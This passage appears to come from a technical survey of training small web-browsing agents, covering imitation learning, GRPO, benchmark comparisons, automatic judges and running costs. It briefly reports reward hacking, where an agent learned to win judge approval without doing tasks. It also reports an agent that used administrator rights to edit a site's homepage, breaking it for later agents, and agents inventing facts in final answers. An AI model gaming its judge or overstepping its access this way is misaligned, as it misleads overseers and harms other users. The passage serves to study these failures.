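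Reinforcement learning doesn't prevent forgetting altogether. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) cites work on mathematical reasoning in which models lost abilities partway through training under both methods, with forgetting scores from 6.4% to 56.1%. These scores count problems that a model solved at some point in training but not at the end, so luck can inflate them. A model with a constant 5% chance of solving a problem would almost certainly solve it at least once in 100 saved versions but usually fail it in the last.

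Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing some of the model's original training data into the new data, a method called replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that also includes responses sampled from the model before fine-tuning, chosen to cover the skills its developers want to keep. Reducing forgetting also matters for safety, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

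Another option is to keep the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones, called an adapter. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics lowered a 7B Llama model's scores on three general tests, whereas removing an adapter restores the original model exactly. A developer can therefore use the adapter for browsing and remove it for other work. But the comparison doesn't include the model's scores with the adapter attached, which is when a web agent would need to remember the airport code.

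## Can a small trained model match a large prompted one?

On the web benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, models with 4 to 8 billion parameters have matched or beaten prompted models many times their size, after training on a stronger model's successful attempts and then on their own. These comparisons vary in how well they support training, because some of the prompted agents had poor scaffolds and many of their scores came from other papers with different rules. The best evidence comes from two experiments that ran the small and the large model in the same scaffold.

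### The current recipe

Most developers now follow roughly the same four steps. *OpenWebRL*, from the University of Illinois and Microsoft, reports numbers for each step. Its agent starts from Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, an open model from Alibaba that takes screenshots as input.

1. A stronger model attempts many tasks. Here Qwen3-VL-235B, with 235 billion weights, made four attempts at each of 15,601 tasks, or about 62,000 attempts.
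2. A judge picks out the successes. GPT-4.1 read the answers, actions and screenshots. The developers then kept the shortest success per task from one group of popular websites and capped the number per site, which left 412 trajectories from 70 websites.
3. The small model learns to imitate those trajectories.
4. The small model attempts new tasks on live websites, and training makes the attempts that the judge accepts more probable. This stage used about 2,200 tasks and 54,000 attempts.

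In the last step, an attempt scores 1 if it follows the required format and the judge accepts it, −1 if it ends in repeated malformed commands, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's performance depends heavily on which model judges its work during training. With an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model as judge, the agent's reward rose while its real success rate fell, because it had learned to get favorable verdicts without doing the tasks, a problem known as reward hacking. The developers then trained a judge of the same size on 12,500 of GPT-4.1's verdicts. The agent trained with this judge averaged 68.3%, compared with 68.4% for the one trained with GPT-4.1 as judge.

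### Scoring attempts against each other

The usual algorithm for the fourth step is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The reinforcement-learning update in the first section compares each reward with a learned estimate V of what the agent would normally earn. GRPO does without that estimate. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward Rᵢ with those of the group:

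Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R).

Suppose the agent makes four attempts and one succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. The success then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the successful attempt, and lowers the probability of what it wrote in each failure a third as strongly. If three of the four attempts succeed, each success gets 0.58 and the failure gets −1.73, so the rarer outcome always has the larger effect. (Some developers divide by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5 in the first case.)

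Like the PPO algorithm in WebGPT, GRPO limits the size of each update. OpenWebRL stops raising a token's probability once it is 28% higher than when the agent made the attempts, and stops lowering it once it is 20% lower.

GRPO does not solve the credit assignment problem, because it assigns the same advantage to every step of an attempt. If all four attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. OpenWebRL discards these groups and those in which every attempt succeeds, so training concentrates on tasks that the agent solves only some of the time.

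### Why imitation comes first

A weak model produces too few groups that contain both successes and failures. If it succeeds in 6% of its attempts on every task, a group of four attempts has a 1 − 0.94⁴ ≈ 22% chance of containing a success. At a success rate of 20%, the chance is 59%. In practice, a weak model's successes come mostly from the easiest tasks, so it may never receive a reward on the harder ones.

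In *WEBAGENT-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried leaving out the imitation stage. Qwen2.5-3B completed 6.1% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite before reinforcement learning and slightly fewer after it. They suspect that the model rarely earned a reward because it kept writing incomplete commands. When they first trained it to imitate recorded solutions, it reached 20.0%, and the same reinforcement learning then raised that to 33.9%.

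OpenWebRL started from a better model, which could learn without imitation but stayed about 10 points behind the version trained with imitation first on Online-Mind2Web. Most of the gap was on hard tasks, where reinforcement learning raised success by 22.3 points after imitation and by only 2.3 points without it.

But more imitation can limit how much reinforcement learning improves the agent afterward. When the OpenWebRL team used 1,900 less carefully chosen trajectories instead of 412, the agent began reinforcement learning from a strong position but soon stopped improving and finished lower. Wei and colleagues added long written reasoning from a stronger model to the demonstrations. This raised the score after imitation from 20.0% to 24.5%, but reinforcement learning then raised it only to 30.3%. Both groups suspect that heavy imitation makes the model's attempts less varied. That would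 hurt GRPO in particular, since it learns only from differences between attempts.

*OpenWebRL* also compared GRPO with training the agent to imitate its own successful attempts as it made them. Excluding tasks that ended in blocked pages and similar faults, the success rate rose above 50% with GRPO but fell below 30% with self-imitation. A method much like self-imitation worked well in *WebGym*, so the drop may depend on the set-up.

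### WebRL and WebAgent-R1

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported the first prominent results of this kind in *WebRL*. They wanted to train open models on WebArena's websites but had only about 1,000 training instructions with solutions. Their system therefore wrote new tasks based on those the agent had just failed, aiming for a difficulty the agent could nearly manage.

The new tasks had no program to check the result, so Qi and colleagues trained a reward model. It reads the instruction, the list of actions and the final page, and the reward is 1 if it gives "YES" a higher probability than "NO". To limit forgetting, they replayed earlier successes and penalised the agent for drifting from its policy in the previous round. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy π\* satisfies

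β log[π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = A(s, a),

where π_ref is the previous policy, s is the page with the action history, and A is the advantage of action a. Each action's log-probability should thus rise by its advantage divided by β. Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning makes the same kind of correction without changing any weights.

Wei and colleagues simplified the method. They trained on 9,460 recorded trajectories, then used GRPO on the 647 WebArena tasks outside the test set, scoring attempts with the benchmark's own programs. Their agent reads HTML, and the scaffold replaces each earlier page with a short placeholder to save memory. The table combines the results from both papers.

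| Model | Method | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Prompted | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | WebAgent-R1 | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitation only | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WebRL | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WebAgent-R1 | 44.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | Prompted | 36.9% |
| o3 | Prompted | 39.4% |

The gains over the untrained small models are far too large to be luck, but the lead over the large models is less certain. GPT-4 Turbo scored 17.6% with a basic scaffold, and AgentOccam had more than doubled a similar score on the full WebArena. The task sets differ, but a good scaffold might well have closed most of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and WebRL.

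OpenAI's o3 is a stronger baseline, and the 8B model leads it by nine tasks out of 165, about one standard error. Reported scores for a single method can differ by five tasks. WebRL's 70B model scores 49.1% (81 tasks) in the first version of the paper, 47.3% (78 tasks) in the published abstract, and 46.1% (76 tasks) in the later comparison with Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning.

The prompt also had a large effect. When Wei and colleagues instructed o4-mini to write its thinking before each action, its success rate rose from 15.9% to 36.9%. This is surprising because o4-mini is a reasoning model, already trained to think before it answers. Its replies grew only from 56 tokens to 57, but it took ten steps per task instead of five, so the format may have kept it from stopping early. A developer who had tested only the first prompt would have concluded that the trained model was far better.

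Finally, the trained agents had practised on the five websites used in the test, and the prompted agents had not. The WebArena-Lite results therefore support training a small model for known websites, but are weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones.

### Dividing the computing budget

If both stages help, a developer has to decide how much compute to spend on each. A large teacher's attempts are good examples but take a lot of compute, and the failed ones take as much as the rest. The small model's own attempts take less compute but are less informative. Vattikonda and colleagues, at ServiceNow and the Mila institute in Montreal, measured the compute for both in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Combining the two stages on MiniWoB++ gave the saving mentioned earlier, from about 11 × 10¹⁸ operations to 6 × 10¹⁸.

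The table gives success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, its teacher (Llama 3.3 70B) and two proprietary models. "Familiar" means new versions of the training tasks.

| Model | MiniWoB++, familiar | MiniWoB++, new | WorkArena, familiar | WorkArena, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, prompted | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| 8B, imitation only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
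| 8B, both | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| 70B teacher, prompted | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.7% | 64.3% | 42.1% | 55.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 70.5% | 70.4% | 52.5% | 70.0% |

On the short tasks, the small model matched its teacher and GPT-4o. On WorkArena, it matched its teacher on familiar tasks but fell 15 points behind on new ones. Training closed about 80% of the gap with GPT-4o on familiar WorkArena tasks and 48% on new ones. The large models' broader skill therefore still helped on unfamiliar tasks that took more steps.

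Training also failed completely on 14 of the 33 kinds of WorkArena task, many of which involved sorting or filtering lists. Vattikonda and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's limits and sparse rewards. If the teacher never solves a task, the student has no successful examples to imitate, and it learns nothing from GRPO unless it sometimes finds the solution itself.

When the agent did earn a reward, it sometimes earned it in the wrong way. In a task to order hardware through a catalogue, the agent used its administrator rights to add a direct link to the order form on its homepage. The order counted as a success, but the change to the page remained and caused other agents that later used the site to fail.

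The study also gives reason not to read too much into one training run, because the best settings changed with how much imitation training came first. For example, steering training towards half-mastered tasks helped a model that had no imitation training but harmed one that did. To estimate which settings mattered, Vattikonda and colleagues resampled their 1,370 runs 1,000 times and counted how often each setting produced the best result. In a 2025 conference abstract based on only 240 configurations, they recommend using a third of the computing budget for the teacher's attempts, but that fraction may not carry over to other models and websites.

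### Imitation alone: MolmoWeb

Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI skipped reinforcement learning in *MolmoWeb* and collected far more examples. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion weights on 278,500 trajectories and millions of exercises in locating page elements and answering questions about screenshots. Some trajectories came from people, and others from a program that followed links along known paths. Most of the data for whole tasks came from Gemini 3 Flash, which read each page as an accessibility tree and chose elements by number. A program converted those choices into screen coordinates so that the MolmoWeb models, which see only screenshots, could learn from them.

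The student stayed behind its teacher on all four live-web benchmarks. DeepShop is a set of 150 shopping tasks with several conditions each.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted (teacher) | 85.6% | 44.8% | 55.3% | 63.5% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 78.2% | 35.3% | 42.3% | 49.5% |

Gupta and colleagues note that Gemini is presumably much larger. It also had an easier task, because it could name an element instead of pointing to it and could read text directly instead of from an image. They did not separate the effect of model size from that of the easier task.

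Adding more of the same data would probably not close the gap. With an earlier version of the dataset, a model trained on a tenth of the data scored 63.2% on WebVoyager, and one trained on all of it scored 68.5%. On Online-Mind2Web, the scores were 20.4% and 21.9%.

Human demonstrations helped surprisingly little. Gupta and colleagues had people and the Gemini agent each complete the same 2,700 tasks, then trained one model on each set. The model trained on human demonstrations completed 35.4% of WebVoyager tasks, and the one trained on Gemini's completed 53.0%. People explored unfamiliar sites and took detours, while Gemini could see the structure of each page and tended to go straight to the target. WebGPT was built on human demonstrations in 2021, but for routine browsing, demonstrations from a strong model now seem to be both cheaper and more effective.

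When MolmoWeb-8B failed a task, it could often complete it on another attempt. Given four attempts per task, it succeeded at least once on 94.7% of WebVoyager tasks and 60.5% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. A user can't count on those rates, because someone has to recognise which attempt succeeded. But they suggest the model already had much of the necessary skill and used it unreliably. Reinforcement learning is well suited to that problem, as Gupta and colleagues note.

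### OpenWebRL against GPT-5

*OpenWebRL* reports that OpenWebRL-4B, which is half the size of MolmoWeb-8B, averages 68.4% on three live-web benchmarks, compared with 65.8% for a prompted GPT-5.

| Agent | Step limit | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, prompted | 30 | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| The same after imitation | 30 | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
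| OpenWebRL-4B | 30 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, prompted (teacher) | 30 | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5, prompted, accessibility tree | 30 | 70.6% | 41.9% | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5, prompted, numbered boxes | 100 | 90.6% | 57.7% | 49.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemini computer-use model | 100 | 88.6% | 57.3% | 62.0% | 69.3% |

The lead over GPT-5 depends on how one averages. GPT-5 did much better on WebVoyager, which has 595 tasks in this version, and worse on the other two, which have 300 and 150. The reported average gives each benchmark equal weight. Counting every task equally instead, GPT-5 completed about 75% and OpenWebRL-4B about 71%. Neither method is wrong, but a ranking that reverses so easily can't settle much. (WebVoyager is also the oldest of the three and the easiest.)

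The step limits seem to favour GPT-5, which could take 100 steps, while OpenWebRL-4B could take 30. Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added 10.5 points to the average of a prompted Gemini 3 Flash. However, OpenWebRL-4B can issue several commands in one step, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter, so its 30 steps may contain many more than 30 actions.

The GPT-5 scores also come from a different team, which tested the model in 2025 for a paper on Microsoft's Fara-7B. Live websites and evaluation details can change between tests. For OpenAI's computer-use model, *OpenWebRL* lists 58.3% on Online-Mind2Web, while Liu and colleagues list 42.9%. That 15.4-point difference is larger than OpenWebRL-4B's 9-point lead over GPT-5 on the same benchmark.

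GPT-5 is no longer the best model a developer could prompt. *WebArena-Pro*, a benchmark from November 2026, uses GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenWebRL-4B matched a good prompted agent of 2025, which is impressive for a model of its size, but that result doesn't show that it would match an agent using either of these newer models.

### The same scaffold for both

The comparison between OpenWebRL-4B and its teacher avoids most of these problems. Both models worked from screenshots, in the same scaffold and with a limit of 30 steps. The student beat its 235B teacher on all three benchmarks, by 7.7, 3.3 and 7.3 points. The lead is about three standard errors when pooled over all 1,045 tasks, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The student was 10 points behind after imitation alone and overtook its teacher after reinforcement learning.

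Liu and colleagues make another such comparison in their work on RMSWeb. They tested Qwen3-VL at 8 and 32 billion parameters, before and after training on GPT-5.1's successes, using the same scaffold and judging rules for all four versions.

| Model | Training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 51.1% | 36.6% | 23.3% |
| 8B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 86.4% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
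| 32B | None | 75.7% | 53.7% | 39.6% |
| 32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 87.6% | 68.1% | 59.3% |

The trained 8B model beat the untrained 32B model by 11 to 18 points. Quadrupling the size added 16 to 25 points among untrained models, but less than 2 points after training. OpenWebRL shows the same pattern, with the 4B model averaging 68.4% and the 8B model 68.7%. Size may matter less once a model has learned how to browse, at least on tasks of this difficulty. Blocked pages and other faults also limit every agent's score, which makes good agents look more alike.

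Both experiments still give the trained models some advantages. The developers removed training tasks that resembled the test tasks, but popular websites appear in both training and tests. The prompted models also used a plain scaffold, and nobody spent months improving their prompts.

The small models also depended on large ones for training. GPT-5.1 produced the trajectories for RMSWeb, and OpenWebRL used a 235B model as teacher and GPT-4.1 as judge. Wei and colleagues came closest to doing without a large model, because programs judged the attempts in their reinforcement-learning stage, but they too began with recorded solutions. A small model can learn a skill from a large one, and even improve on it, but these experiments don't show that it could have learned the skill without one.

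### What each costs to run

Running costs are the main practical reason to want a small model. *WebArena-Pro* lists the cost of running several current agents on 300 tasks, including retries but not website hosting.

| Scaffold | Model | 300 tasks | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | Claude Opus 4.7 | about $800 | $2.67 |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | $689 | $2.30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | $386 | $1.29 |
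| OpenCode | Kimi 3.1 Pro | $340 | $1.13 |
| Codex | GPT 6.1 Sol | $166 | $0.55 |

*WebChallenger* (2026) describes an agent that runs on small open models. The agent used about 270,000 tokens per task, which would cost roughly 3 cents from a commercial provider. The large models in the table cost 18 to 89 times as much per task, although the benchmarks and the quality of the work differ. The agent's developers ran the models on their own machine, and the electricity for four benchmarks cost about $23 over 20 days. Running models locally also helps with sensitive tasks, since the pages a user visits need not leave the user's device.

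A developer also has to pay for training. OpenWebRL's main run took about 300 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips and $545.50 in judge fees. At an assumed $5 an hour, the chips would cost $1,500. Judging the teacher's 62,000 attempts at the same price per verdict would add about $790, and generating the attempts would cost nearly $1,900 even at 3 cents each. The total is about $4,700. If the trained model costs 3 cents a task, the developer would recover this after roughly 1,800 tasks if the model replaced the most expensive agent in the table, or 9,000 if it replaced the cheapest.

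This estimate leaves out salaries and failed experiments, which could easily cost more than everything else. It also assumes that the small model succeeds as often as the large one. 9,000 tasks is not many for a company that runs the same kinds of task every day, but prompting is clearly cheaper for someone with a few hundred varied tasks.

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent cheaper to run. During OpenWebRL's training, the average attempt shrank from 14.0 steps to 8.9, and the model's output per attempt fell from 10,900 tokens to 7,900.

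Liu and colleagues argue that the money saved by using a cheap model can go toward extra attempts. They calculate that their 8B agent reaches the accuracy of agents based on GPT-5 and Gemini with a few tries per task, at a fraction of the cost. But they too count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and a real user would still have to pick out the successful attempt.

### The prompted models have had training too

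When Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM to shop in 2022, nobody had trained the model to operate a browser. Many large models now have such training. In January 2025, OpenAI introduced its Computer-Using Agent as a model that combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. The system card for Operator, the product that used it, describes a method much like the one above, in which supervised learning taught the model to read screens and control the mouse and keyboard, and reinforcement learning taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to surprises. As described earlier, OpenAI also trained its research agent on browsing tasks.

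Google also offers a computer-use model, the one compared with OpenWebRL-4B. Gupta and colleagues note that such systems take screenshots as input and return clicks and keystrokes, but their makers disclose little about the training data or the full method. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a current model's skill on the web comes from general ability and how much from practice on websites.

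The benchmark results are only suggestive. OpenAI's specialised computer-use model averaged 51.3% on OpenWebRL's three benchmarks, while GPT-5, a later general-purpose model, averaged 65.8% with a prompt and numbered boxes. GPT-5's general ability may have overtaken the specialised training, or OpenAI may have included similar training in GPT-5. Either way, a developer who prompts such a model is using training that someone else paid for, so comparing prompted and trained models partly means comparing a large company's broad training with a small team's narrow training.

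ReAct's format has also become a standard form of training data. Each step in MolmoWeb's dataset pairs a short thought with an action. People's demonstrations don't come with thoughts, so the developers had them written afterwards. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the thoughts' uneven quality is one reason the human data helped so little. Vattikonda and colleagues likewise kept the teacher's written reasoning in their training examples.

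OpenWebRL's scaffold is a ReAct loop. The agent keeps only the latest screenshot but all of its earlier thoughts, which serve as its memory of pages it can no longer see. Training the agent without those earlier thoughts lowered success by 14.6 points on WebVoyager, 23.7 on Online-Mind2Web and 8.6 on DeepShop. No other memory change the developers tested lowered success as much, and keeping a second screenshot did not consistently help.

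Some developers train the model to copy the teacher's actions more strictly than its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues fall back on imitation during reinforcement learning, they don't apply it to the model's reasoning, so that the model doesn't have to adopt the teacher's way of thinking.

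## How far the reported success rates can be trusted

By early 2025, OpenAI's Operator and the open-source agent Browser Use had both reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, which tests agents on 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web partly to check such claims, and ran six agents on its 300 tasks. At least two people judged each attempt, and a third settled disagreements. The table also gives the verdicts of WebJudge, an automatic judge that the group built and ran with two OpenAI models.

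| Agent | People | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

Browser Use's success rate fell from almost 90% to 30.0%, and Agent-E's from 73.2% to 28.0%. Neither beat SeeAct, which was more than a year old. Only eight tasks separate the bottom four agents, which is too small a gap to rank them.

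SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E all ran on GPT-4o, according to a list kept by Steel.dev, a vendor of browser software. A year of work on scaffolds had therefore not measurably changed GPT-4o's success rate on these tasks. The two agents that did much better used newer models, and OpenAI had trained Operator's model to use a mouse and keyboard.

### Why WebVoyager flattered its agents

A language model generated many of WebVoyager's tasks from modified Mind2Web tasks, and a lot of them need little navigation. To show this, Xue and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent that only typed a query into Google, opened a result and checked whether the answer was there. It completed 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks but 22 of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, including about half of the easy ones and only one of the 33 hard ones.

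WebVoyager's automatic judge was also unreliable. It accepted some failed attempts because it reads the agent's final answer along with the screenshots, and agents sometimes invent facts in that answer. With GPT-4o as the judge, it agreed with people on 73.9% of attempts. Agreement was lower on long attempts, and Operator's attempts often produced more than 100 screenshots.

Browser Use's reported score relied on this judge, so its fall of almost 60 points reflects both harder tasks and stricter grading. Xue and colleagues also started each agent on a named website and told it not to use Google, which removed the shortcut. They don't estimate how much each change contributed.

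Web tests also go out of date. When Xue and colleagues rechecked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, the 2023 dataset, 47% were either impossible or had outdated solutions. They have promised to replace expired tasks in Online-Mind2Web with others of similar difficulty, so two agents tested a year apart may face somewhat different tasks.

### What an automatic judge gets wrong

Human grading is too slow for everyday development, so many published scores come from a model. WebJudge first lists the task's requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the relevant ones. Finally, it uses these and the list of actions to decide whether the attempt succeeded. It doesn't read the agent's own answer, and OSU NLP, the Ohio State group that maintains the benchmark, tells developers to omit such output from the records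 they submit because it causes too many false passes.

With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts, and its success rates were off by only 3.8 points on average. The success rates look more accurate than the individual verdicts because opposite errors cancel. Let r be the share of all tasks on which the judge rejects a success, and w the share on which it accepts a failure. Then

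r + w = 1 − agreement

r − w = human score − judge's score.

WebJudge agreed with human labels on 83.7% of Operator's 300 tasks, and its success rate for Operator was 3.0 percentage points lower than the human one. These figures imply that it rejected about 29 of Operator's 184 successes and accepted about 20 of its 116 failures. If WebJudge rejected the same share of every agent's successes, an agent that completed all 300 tasks would score about 84%.

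The errors don't affect all agents equally. Steel.dev lists both human and WebJudge scores for some agents from 2025. Human judges gave Google's Gemini 2.5 computer-use model 69.0% and Claude 4.5 55.0%, while WebJudge gave them 57.3% and 59.3%, turning Gemini's 14-point lead into a 2-point deficit. *OpenWebRL* also lists 57.3% for Gemini, so its small trained agent's lead of almost ten points over Gemini may be partly due to the judge.

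Programs that check the outcome make errors too, mostly by failing attempts that succeeded. Xue and colleagues compared human judgments with the results of WebArena's checking programs on a sample of attempts. People passed 55.1% of Claude 3.7's attempts, while the programs passed 30.8%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 42.3% and 25.6%.

This strictness could favour trained agents. Wei and colleagues trained their 8B agent with WebArena's programs as the reward. An agent trained this way can learn to give answers in exactly the form the programs accept, while a prompted agent may lose points for a correct answer in another form. Nobody has measured how much of the trained agents' lead on WebArena comes from this.

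### Model, scaffold and luck

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* helps separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, because its Princeton-led team ran most of its models in both SeeAct and Browser-Use. The scores below come from the leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page, and each is from a single run.

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 32.0% |
| o3 | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
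| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 31.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 29.0% |

The standard error of a success rate p over n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 40% of 300 tasks, that is √(0.4 × 0.6/300) ≈ 2.8 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of √2 × 2.8 ≈ 4.0 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of about 8 points or more.

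That threshold is somewhat too strict, because the agents attempt the same tasks and will both find many of them easy or impossible. If d is the number of tasks that exactly one of the two agents completes, the standard error of the difference is about √d tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 completes ten more tasks with Browser-Use than with SeeAct. If the two versions' results differed on 60 tasks, the standard error would be about eight tasks, so the lead could still easily be luck.

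With each model in its better scaffold, GPT-5 completed only seven more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4, which is little evidence that it is the better agent. But GPT-5 completed 31 more tasks in SeeAct than in Browser-Use, and o4-mini completed 40 more, and those gaps are too large to dismiss. Picking out striking pairs is still risky. The page lists 22 runs, which make 231 pairs, and about a dozen would differ significantly at the 5% level even if every agent were equally good.

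*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested ten model settings in both the SeeAct and Browser-Use scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold changed the score by an average of 7.9 points. Neither scaffold was better overall. The paper notes that OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct and Claude models in Browser-Use. GPT-5 scored 5.7 points above Claude Sonnet 4 in SeeAct but 8 points below it in Browser-Use.

More built-in reasoning made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4's scores. With the high reasoning setting, the model scored 39.3% in Browser-Use, compared with 40.0% without it, and its score in SeeAct did not change.

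Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best outside both of these scaffolds, in Anthropic's own set-up, Claude Computer Use. There it had scored 56.3% with human graders and 47.3% with the stricter version of WebJudge. These scores are 9 to 18 points above its Browser-Use score, which suggests that a model does best with the kind of interface its developer intended for it, though the dates and grading may differ. Testing every model in the same scaffold controls one variable but can still handicap some of them.

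The cost figures are less reliable than the accuracy figures. On October 5, 2026, the team added a notice that the software had counted some responses twice, which exactly doubled the reported cost of the affected models. The team hasn't recalculated the costs, so every dollar figure from this leaderboard, including those in the first section, may be up to twice the true cost. Even if the $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use should be halved and the $246 for the SeeAct run is correct, the Browser-Use run still cost about three times as much, for a gain in accuracy that could be due to chance.

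Faults in the surrounding software can also look like faults in the agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes agents that hit a provider's rate limit and stopped without reporting an error. The test counted these runs as wrong answers. One provider replaced a model with a newer version under the same name.

The team also found test tasks in the prompt of the official agent for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The prompt contained worked examples, and some of them came from the test itself. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent, and it discarded the results. Test data can therefore leak into an agent's prompt, although people usually worry about it leaking into training.

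### Above 90% on Online-Mind2Web

By late 2026, several developers had reported scores far higher than those in the 2025 study. The human-graded scores below come from *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, a page by Careerflow, the company that grades submissions for the benchmark. Müller gives Browser Use's result and lists OpenAI's in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*. *Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, reports tests of two models with a scaffold from Microsoft Research.

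| Agent | Score | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hark Handoff | 97.7% | People, through Careerflow |
| Yutori Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | People, through Careerflow |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97% | The developer's own AI judge |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI's set-up | 93% | Not published |
| GPT-5.4 in Webwright | 86.7% | The benchmark's automatic judge |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Webwright | 84.7% | The benchmark's automatic judge |

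The human-graded scores deserve the most weight. Several reviewers judge each attempt, and a further check resolves disagreements. But developers pay Careerflow $3,500 for this grading, and part of the fee goes to the Ohio State group. The fee doesn't depend on the result, but a grader whose customers all hope for high scores has some reason to be lenient. Only one task separates the top two agents.

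Vendors' pages also contain mistakes. Careerflow gives an agent called ACT-2 the same four figures that Steel.dev lists for the older ACT-1, which looks like a copying error. Kohli (2026) writes in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web* that every agent except Operator scored around 30% in the 2025 study, overlooking Claude Computer Use 3.7. Steel.dev lists a score of 90% for an agent called TinyFish, while Müller lists 81%.

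The ten-point gap between GPT-5.4 in Webwright and the leaders may come largely from WebJudge's errors. If WebJudge marked successes as failures at the rate calculated for Operator, a perfect agent would score 84%, slightly less than GPT-5.4 did. WebJudge may make fewer errors on Webwright's attempts, partly because Lu and colleagues told the agent to save screenshots of the critical points. But the difference in performance between agents that automatic judges score in the high 80s and agents that humans score in the high 90s is probably smaller than the difference in their scores.

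Müller rejects WebJudge for a different reason. Newer agents write code and collect data directly from a page, so the screenshots may not show where an answer came from, and a screenshot-based judge then marks it as invented. Browser Use therefore built a judge that can investigate the evidence, and tuned it to match human verdicts. The argument is reasonable, and the company has published its results and judgments, but its 97% score isn't directly comparable with anyone else's.

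Both Browser Use and Webwright improved by changing the scaffold rather than the weights. Browser Use had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeatedly rewrite its web agent and test each version. The biggest improvement came from letting the agent use Python to read pages. Webwright gives the model only a terminal, in which it writes programs that control the browser. A short program can fill in a whole form in one step. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 did better this way than when it chose screen coordinates one action at a time. On Odysseys, a set of 200 long tasks across several websites, it scored 60.1% with Webwright and 33.5% on its own.

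Repeatedly rewriting a scaffold can overfit it to a test, much as training can overfit a model. Müller acknowledges that the process drifts towards fixes for single tasks, and reports spending most of the review time rejecting them. Browser Use keeps some tasks out of the process and tests on those. A prompted agent of 2026 may have had thousands of practice attempts, even though nobody changed its weights.

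### A third of tasks on ClawBench

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) gives a very different impression. Its 153 tasks, set on 144 live websites, require agents to submit something, such as a food order, an appointment booking or a job application. In most earlier live tests, agents have to find something instead.

To avoid placing real orders, a person first completes each task and marks the final request the browser would send to the website. When an agent sends the same request, the scaffold records its contents and blocks it. Everything before that point happens on the real site. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares the agent's attempt with the person's.

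| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 |
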